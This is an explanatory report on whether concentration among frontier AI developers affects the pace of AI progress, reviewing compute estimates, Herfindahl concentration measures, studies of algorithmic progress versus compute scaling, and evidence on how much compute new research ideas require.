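# Market structure and the pace of AI progress: compute scaling and new ideas

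## Who develops frontier AI and how its progress is measured

Frontier AI means the AI models at or near the best current capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Market structure means how many frontier developers there are and how they divide researchers, computing power (compute) and sales. People disagree about whether that division affects how fast AI improves. Some argue that bigger firms speed up progress because they can pay for larger experiments and models. Others argue that too many firms are already doing the same thing, so more money for them would fund repeated work rather than the new ideas AI needs.

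*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) defends the first answer. It argues against the economist Kenneth Arrow, who held in the 1960s that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because its new product takes sales from its old one. Jamison sides with Joseph Schumpeter, who held that firms innovate in order to reshape markets, so today's large firms are the result of past innovations. His evidence comes mostly from mergers, including ones in hard drives and cloud computing, where research spending or results often improved afterwards. He grants that outcomes vary. Mergers in those industries are also evidence about AI developers only by analogy.

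*Neural Network Effects*, a summary of a working paper published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, raises the concern that fewer independent developers means less diversity in approaches to AI. This differs from the concern that developers are too similar. If every firm follows the same recipe, the number of firms has little effect on diversity.

### Three kinds of concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a resource, so the term means little unless the resource is specified. In AI, at least three resources matter: researchers, compute and sales.

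Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Five equal firms have 20% each, which gives 5 × 20² = 2,000. Five firms with shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 give 2,500 + 400 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 3,200. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so the unequal market is about as concentrated as one with three equal firms. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. If the firm with 50% buys one of those with 10%, the index rises from 3,200 to 4,200.

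If the same five firms employ equal numbers of researchers and hold compute in the lopsided proportions, but one firm makes all the sales, the industry scores 2,000 for researchers, 3,200 for compute and 10,000 for sales. A merger, an export control or a large chip order can change one of these scores while barely affecting the others.

### The field in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the usual measure for comparing developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, computes it by combining more than 50 benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and that it scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6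 Astra. OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places those two models at the top of the index.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the same pair at the top of a separate index, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The order depends on the test. In the mid-November ranking on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon came first, a second Google model was statistically level with it, and Meta came third, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi and Tencent. There are also the neolabs, new and heavily funded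 companies that put long-term research before products.

Leads at the frontier have generally been short since early 2024. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. This count overstates the turnover among firms because it includes firms overtaking their own models, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, and because it includes any gain, however small. The later record is similar. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level with Astra, and Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Short leads could mean that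 ideas pass quickly between firms, but they are equally consistent with several firms with similar resources reaching similar results independently.

The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, between January and May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Even six months may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes keep their strongest models unreleased. On cybersecurity tasks, the lag was six to seven months in October.

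Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This lag and the lag of open-weight models partly involve the same companies, since many open-weight developers are Chinese.

Compute is harder for outsiders to measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative estimates for the end of 2025, using the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as the unit.

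| Developer | Compute available at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| Meta's AI laboratory | perhaps half of the 2.3 million that Meta owned |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |

If DeepMind had 1.9 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic and Meta had 1 million each, the five developers together had a little over 6 million. The Herfindahl index for compute among them is then about 2,300, not far from the 2,000 for five equal firms. Their combined total was less than half of the world's working AI chips, which Epoch estimates at around 16 million H100-equivalents. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services.

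These shares are changing, however. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold and the world's about threefold. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and if that gap in growth persists, they hold 40% after two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. Anthropic has since grown faster than OpenAI and spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It rents part of its new capacity, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. The measured concentration of compute therefore depends on whether one counts the chips a firm owns or the chips it uses, and the second measure is the relevant one for the pace of research.

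The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

There is no comparable estimate for researchers. Epoch AI's database of AI companies includes staff counts, but these also cover people who sell, manage and maintain products, so they are a poor guide to the size of a company's research effort. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the compute-rich firms also attract a large share of the most sought-after people.

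Sales appear more unevenly distributed than capability. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, although their models are only months behind. The field had looked crowded two years earlier. INET counted 14 companies whose models had passed the original GPT-4 by October 2024, during a price war that left some of the leaders barely covering their running costs.

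### Compute, methods and the speed of progress

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas, mostly in trial runs that never become products. Inference is running a finished model to answer users. All three use the same stock of chips, so a firm that serves more customers has fewer left for research unless it buys more. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their compute budget on experiments and less on final training runs.

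Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, although data on closed models are thin after early 2025. INET gives a similar figure of 4.1-fold a year over the 15 years to 2024. At 4.5-fold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold about every 18 months.

Models also improve through algorithmic progress, which is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. Researchers put algorithmic progress and compute growth on one scale using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a new method. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 10²⁵, the gain is 3. A developer that adopts the new method and also doubles its training compute matches what the old method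 would achieve with six times the original compute.

Two models from the summer of 2025 show why compute alone is a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, which scored 147 on the capabilities index, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth as much. This ratio is not a reliable estimate of compute-equivalent gain, because Epoch labels both compute figures speculative and suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The gain from a method can also depend on scale. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so firms that can afford large runs benefit more from it.

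A change in market structure could affect progress in two ways. A level effect is a one-off jump in capability, after which improvement continues at the old speed. A rate effect is a lasting change in the speed itself. If the five American developers had pooled all their compute at the end of 2025, the result would have been a level effect. The merged firm would have had three to four times as much compute as OpenAI, whose own compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it would have had the compute OpenAI was on course to have a little under a year later. A rate effect would occur if some other arrangement raised yearly growth from fourfold to fivefold. Compute would then be 25% higher than it would otherwise have been after one year, about twice as high after three years, and about three times as high after five. Small rate effects overtake large level effects if they last, but they are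 much harder to detect in a few years of data.

### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that market structure matters, and that its best form depends on the source of progress, runs as follows.

1. AI improves through more compute and through new ideas.
2. Pooling resources in a few firms helps with compute, because one large firm can mount training runs and experiments that several small ones cannot.
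3. Spreading researchers over many firms helps with ideas, because independent groups try more approaches.
4. So the best market structure depends on which of the two, compute or ideas, drives progress.

Nearly everyone accepts that compute and ideas both contribute to AI progress. They can't be neatly divided between large firms that supply compute and many smaller ones that supply ideas, because testing ideas takes compute, and a firm with more of it can run more tests at larger scale. Epoch AI points out that modern language models built on the Transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which are among the firms with the most compute. This counts against the idea that small independent groups are the natural source of breakthroughs, but less than it seems to. Those firms could also outbid others for talent,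 and their record alone doesn't show how much of their success came from compute.

Independence between groups helps only if they do different things and others eventually learn what they found. If ten firms run the same experiment in secret, for example, each pays for the same result.

The balance between compute and ideas can also change. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Once they use most of that supply, their growth must slow towards the growth rate of chip production. Epoch AI expects this within a few years unless the whole build-out accelerates. Conclusions about the balance drawn while training compute grows fourfold a year could therefore be wrong when it grows at half that pace.

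## How much of recent progress came from compute and how much from new methods

Outsiders can roughly estimate training compute, but nobody can measure methods directly. Researchers therefore usually estimate how much of the gain in capability the extra compute would have produced on its own, and credit methods with the rest. Economists estimate productivity growth in the same way, as the growth in output that remains after they account for extra workers and machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual assumption as C = A × T, where T is training compute, A is the quality of methods, and C is capability on a scale that would rise in proportion to compute if methods did not change.

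Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their shares of progress are calculated from the logarithms of their growth factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and improvement in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold a year. If efficiency improves twofold, the product of the two grows tenfold a year, and compute accounts for log 5 / log 10, or 70%, of the growth. If efficiency improves sixfold, compute accounts for 47%. The uncertainty about methods is therefore large enough to change which of the two contributed more. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a forecast of what would follow if AI systems took over AI research, assumes an even split.

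Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* presents the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that most later work starts from. They compared the loss of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They fitted a formula in which loss falls with model size, the amount of training data, and the passing years, which stand for better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Compute grew about ten-million-fold, so by this estimate it supplied roughly 60% of the progress. However, the formula treats all developers as having equally good methods in any given year, which can't be right.

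### Compute and test scores for 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences between developers. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

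log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Log-odds stretch the ends of the percentage scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. The period effect captures methods that the whole field adopted. The developer effect captures what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

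The paper estimates that shared algorithmic progress between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025) was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. With the same compute and developer, a model from the last period scores 0.69 higher in log-odds than one from the first. Tenfold more compute adds 0.79, so matching that gain with compute alone would take 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5 times as much. The same conversion makes DeepSeek's compute 2.3 times as productive as that of small developers, and Microsoft's about 60 times. The largest such advantage is 61-fold. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile get 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th.

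At the frontier, the growth in compute far outweighs all of these factors. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30% after a correction for guessing. The best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance to compute and 88% of the later one's, which they summarize as compute explaining 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The table breaks down the change between the two models. It also shows a second version that leaves out unofficial compute estimates and so ends with DeepSeek V3 instead of GPT-4.5.

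| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

In the GPT-4.5 comparison, compute contributes more than the total observed gain of 2.5, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient in its use of compute by OpenAI's standards.

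That result depends heavily on the figure used for GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai that comes to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released months later.

The version without such estimates also has a problem. It shows compute growing about 80-fold and remaining the largest contributor. But DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text. According to DeepSeek, it uses 37 billion out of 671 billion. The paper's compute figure matches the result of its formula when all 671 billion are counted. With 37 billion, compute would have grown only about fourfold, and its contribution would fall to about 0.5, below that of shared methods. The second column is questionable anyway, since its entries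 sum to 1.2 while the two models' scores imply a change of about 1.8.

The 7.5-fold estimate of shared progress also depends on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues ran the regression separately on the 61 larger models from major developers, the group nearest the frontier. In that group, tenfold more compute adds only 0.47 and the last period adds 0.80, so the same conversion puts shared progress at about 50-fold. The margin of error is wide because there are so few models. On these coefficients, a 5,000-fold rise in compute would still contribute about twice as much as shared methods, compared with four times as much under the 7.5-fold estimate.

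Below the frontier, methods matter far more. Google's Flan-UL2 scored just over 15% on the test in early 2023 with about 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with one-fiftieth of the compute. Shared methods (+0.7) and developers' own techniques (+0.8) made up for the drop in compute. Including models from small developers raises the compute saving to about 8,000-fold.

Part of this contrast comes from how each comparison selects models. People who look for the smallest model that reaches a fixed score will find falling compute and better methods, while those who look for the best model at each date will tend to find the developers that spent most. But small models also have advantages. Developers can repeat small training runs more often, and they can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which researchers call distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver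 of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the larger model that taught it, with 3% of the training compute. The small model's total doesn't include the larger model's compute, so some of the progress credited to methods below the frontier depends on compute already used to train other models.

### Methods that need scale

Both of these statistical approaches assume that a better method reduces compute by the same factor at any scale. If it cuts the compute needed for a small training run by a factor of three, it does the same for a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training their own models.

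The researchers began with ablation experiments, reverting single components of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) to older versions and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by 1.17-fold, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44-fold, and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) by 1.67-fold. Multiplying all the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain. The measured gain of the modern Transformer over the LSTM was only 7.9-fold because the individual gains overlapped. Including generous published estimates for data, text encoding and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

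The missing factor appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. In each case, loss above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of compute, but the powers differed:

- modern Transformer: compute^(−0.093)
- LSTM: compute^(−0.067)

The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its lead grows with compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain rises with roughly the 0.28 power of compute (1 − 0.067/0.093), so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one, and extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives about 77-fold. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. The refinements that came after 2017 hardly changed the slope. A Transformer with four of them removed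 had an exponent of −0.089.

Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Kaplan recommended using most extra compute for bigger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow together, a rule named after its Chinchilla model. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs, but the waste grows with the size of the run.

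Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. At that scale, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to the Transformer improves efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of its logarithm. The 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large, and better data or a long tail of small improvements might explain the difference.

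None of the training runs exceeded about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the curves extrapolate across at least four orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves stay fixed to the measured results at small scale. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice before 2022, but for many models nobody knows whether they did. The broad finding is more reliable than the exact totals, because the two changes account for most of the logarithmic gain throughout the range tested.

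### Why a clean split fails

If the value of a method depends on compute, the usual subtraction gives the wrong answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A (methods) and T (compute), multiplied by T. Better methods then help only when there is enough compute to use them. If both start at 10, capability is 100, and raising A alone leaves it at 100.

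| Capability | Methods stay at 10 | Methods rise to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stays at 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Compute rises to 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In this example, more compute and better methods together raise capability a hundredfold. Compute grows tenfold, leaving a tenfold remainder, so the standard formula attributes half the gain to each. But better methods alone would not have raised capability, and more compute alone would have reached only a tenth of the final level. Most of the gain comes from having both, so neither has a single correct share.

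The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is a milder example of this. Its estimated advantage over the LSTM grew from tens of times to hundreds of times as training runs got bigger, and this growth required no new idea. The 2024 estimate counts the growing advantage as algorithmic progress because it starts with LSTMs. Mertens and colleagues' data begin in late 2022, when the Transformer was already standard, so the same advantage appears in their results as a high return on compute.

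Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of improvement in methods can depend heavily on which model is used as the starting point. Their example is a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. The methods improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but have a constant twofold advantage, and so show no improvement, when measured against ordinary Transformers.

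Mertens and colleagues tested whether the return on compute changed over time. Tenfold more compute added 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last, but the difference was not statistically significant, so their data are consistent with either no change or a sizeable scale-dependent improvement.

### Why estimates of yearly progress differ

Most later estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than the 2024 estimate of 2.8-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a capability scale built from 38 benchmarks instead of loss, the same approach that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. To isolate the effect of compute, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe. They then measured how far frontier models exceeded the capability predicted from their compute. Their central estimate is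 that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The choice of Llama family alone can shift the estimate from fourfold to 20-fold.

Their figures also yield a split that looks quite different from 80–90%. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added about 0.30 units, slightly more than half the total, even with compute held fixed. But the range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

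MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that reached it with the least compute. The estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or reasons through problems. This is the right measure of how quickly others can match an old frontier model with less compute, and it overlaps with the large savings that Mertens and colleagues found below the frontier. The result can depend heavily on the capability level chosen. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or fell about threefold a year, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, or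 fell about 250,000-fold a year.

Data explains another part of the spread. An efficiency gain of tenfold a year would imply a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, though the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from filtered, targeted and machine-written training data. Consistent with this, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

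| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Loss before post-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models across many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's own judgement, all training included | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
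| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Selection bias affects nearly every estimate drawn from released models, because developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller tests. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can make the estimated contribution of methods too low or too high. It is too low if firms with the best methods also run the largest training runs, because a regression then attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. It is too high if good methods let a firm beat its competitors with less compute. In his simulations, true algorithmic progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%.

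As a first pass, Whitfill compared the 2024 estimate with controlled experiments. Data had a much stronger effect on loss in the experiments, with an exponent of 0.37 compared with 0.04 in the estimate, which would mean that the estimate overstated the growth rate about ninefold. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would lower it from 2.8-fold a year to about 1.1-fold. He stresses that many other differences could explain the gap, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed it to the scale of the models in their data. Mertens and colleagues' developer terms remove the part of the problem that stays constant within each company, but not the part that arises when a company improves its methods and then decides to spend more.

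### Whether a large share for compute means ideas matter little

The data behind the 80–90% figure stop too early to show that AI needs chips far more than it needs ideas. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody outside the developers knew how much compute those models use while doing so. According to Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. On that paper's scale, GPT-4.5, the end point of the 5,000-fold comparison, ranks slightly below o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. When Mertens and colleagues put the ten models back in, compute remained the largest contributor at the frontier, but its share fell.

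The gains from reasoning are also hard to attribute to either compute or new methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. The gain came from a new method, but that method works by using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Neither scaling alone nor methods that depend on scale explain this well.

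The estimates also depend on the test used. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress rises from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread of efficiency within companies rises from 41-fold to 186-fold, though compute still accounts for about three-quarters of frontier performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any test with a maximum score, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending keeps growing, because both run out of room to improve. The gap can persist forever if progress is measured by how many times smaller the error rate becomes. Cheap models that pass an old threshold are therefore weak evidence that methods alone could reach the current frontier.

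More fundamentally, a regression of this kind explains only the differences between models. In the full sample, compute explains only 32% of those differences, and 47% is specific to individual models. A method that every developer uses explains none of them, however valuable it is. For example, capability would collapse if every firm lost the Transformer, but the Transformer doesn't help explain why GPT-4.5 beat Llama 2, because both models use it.

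Some ideas also contributed by making large training runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues point to techniques for splitting one training run across many chips, and to changes in network design that keep training stable. These save little or no arithmetic, so an accounting based on FLOP attributes almost no progress to them and counts the growth in compute that followed as scaling.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that methods have not substituted for compute at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a firm is unlikely to hold the lead without access to rapidly growing compute, whether compute accounts for 50% or 90% of progress. Scale-dependent methods strengthen the point because they favour large training runs. The compute share is a poor guide to whether another billion dollars should go to chips or to researchers, because it measures what past growth in compute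 achieved, not what more of either would add now.

The argument about market structure therefore needs a change to premise 4, which is that the best structure depends on whether compute or ideas drive progress. If several firms merged and pooled their compute for larger training runs, the scale-dependent methods they already knew would become more valuable, which is a level effect. The merger would have a rate effect only if the new firm found new methods faster, and that depends partly on how much compute the search takes.

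## How much compute it takes to find and prove a new idea

Before a new method improves a frontier model, somebody usually has to think of it, test it in a small model, and show that it still works in a large one. Thinking of it costs little more than a salary. Testing it takes some compute, and validating it at scale can take a great deal. A small firm can clearly afford the first step, so the dispute is over how far it can get with the other two.

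### Two GPUs or a data centre

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known case that research needs only modest amounts of compute in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the current wave of AI, co-founded OpenAI, and now runs the neolab Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He noted that AlexNet used two GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI runs, and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equated to about two of today's. In the 1990s, he said, researchers had good ideas but lacked the compute to build demonstrations large enough to convince anyone. He argued that researchers now have plenty of compute but few new ideas, because everyone has been scaling up the same recipe.

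The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that the paper reports using a single machine with eight GPUs, and estimates that all its experiments together used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 500,000 times as much. At the rental prices and chip utilisation that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, one H100 could run all the Transformer experiments in about two days for around $100.

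Patel replied that researchers adopted the Transformer because it kept working as they tried it with more and more compute, and that those experiments hadn't made it famous. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would tell which of 50 hypothetical ideas was the next Transformer and which would stop working at scale. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else, and that a really different approach doesn't need the largest possible test. He granted that more compute helps a firm build the best system, especially when its rivals use the same approach.

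Small tests can overstate or understate how well an idea works at scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who observed that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly. Small tests can also understate improvements whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer.

However, the inventor doesn't have to pay for the validation. For example, other companies did much of the work of scaling up Google's Transformer. A small firm can contribute a major idea if its own test persuades someone with more chips, although it may struggle to profit from it.

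### What the large labs spend on experiments

Sutskever also argued that SSI, which had raised $3 billion, is at less of a disadvantage in research compute than it seems. Larger companies raise far more, but he said they use much of their compute for inference, devote much of their research to product features, and split what remains among many separate projects. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

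The published figures don't support the claim about inference very well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion combines a reported $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. The $2 billion is partly a guess. The press reported a research cost of $1 billion a year after OpenAI had spread it over "multiple years", and Epoch assumed that meant two. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter, and they leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

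Anthropic's IPO filing gives firmer evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That $5.93 billion is about twice what SSI had raised in total by the time of the interview.

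Sutskever was closer to the truth for 2025. Serving customers took up to 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of that year. For OpenAI, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute, and its later figures imply a total compute budget of around $17 billion. If both figures are right, R&D took only about half of OpenAI's compute budget.

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, machine-written training data and models that OpenAI never released, so experiments alone cost less than that. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed R&D compute.

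| Developer | R&D compute spending over a year | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video model, whose training cost is very uncertain. The table also shows spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

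Z.ai and MiniMax still do much of their own experimenting, even though they can copy a good deal from the leaders. Epoch AI concludes that copying isn't enough to remove the cost of experiments. Still, the two companies compete with an R&D compute budget around 3–4% the size of OpenAI's.

The claim that large labs spread their research compute thinly is harder to check, because no lab publishes a breakdown by project. It could well be true. If OpenAI had divided its $4.5 billion equally among 20 lines of research, each would have received $225 million, and SSI could spend more than that on a single idea. But a large lab can move compute to a project that starts to look promising. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". SSI could also concentrate its compute on one project, but it has less in total.

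### The compute behind 36 published methods

Barnett's study is the most direct evidence on how much compute it takes to test an idea. He catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

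Barnett examined whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. He found that a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (roughly 10²¹ FLOP), would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. His findings also suggest that small firms and universities can afford to test many ideas. Seven of the innovations came from academic researchers.

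The full list is less encouraging for small groups than the headline. Half of the 36 innovations pass each cap, but only about 12 pass both. Nine of the 36 needed almost no total computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and don't require training a whole model. Many of these are ways of splitting a training run across chips, which researchers can only test if they have the chips. One from 2021 used hardware equal to nearly 500 H100s.

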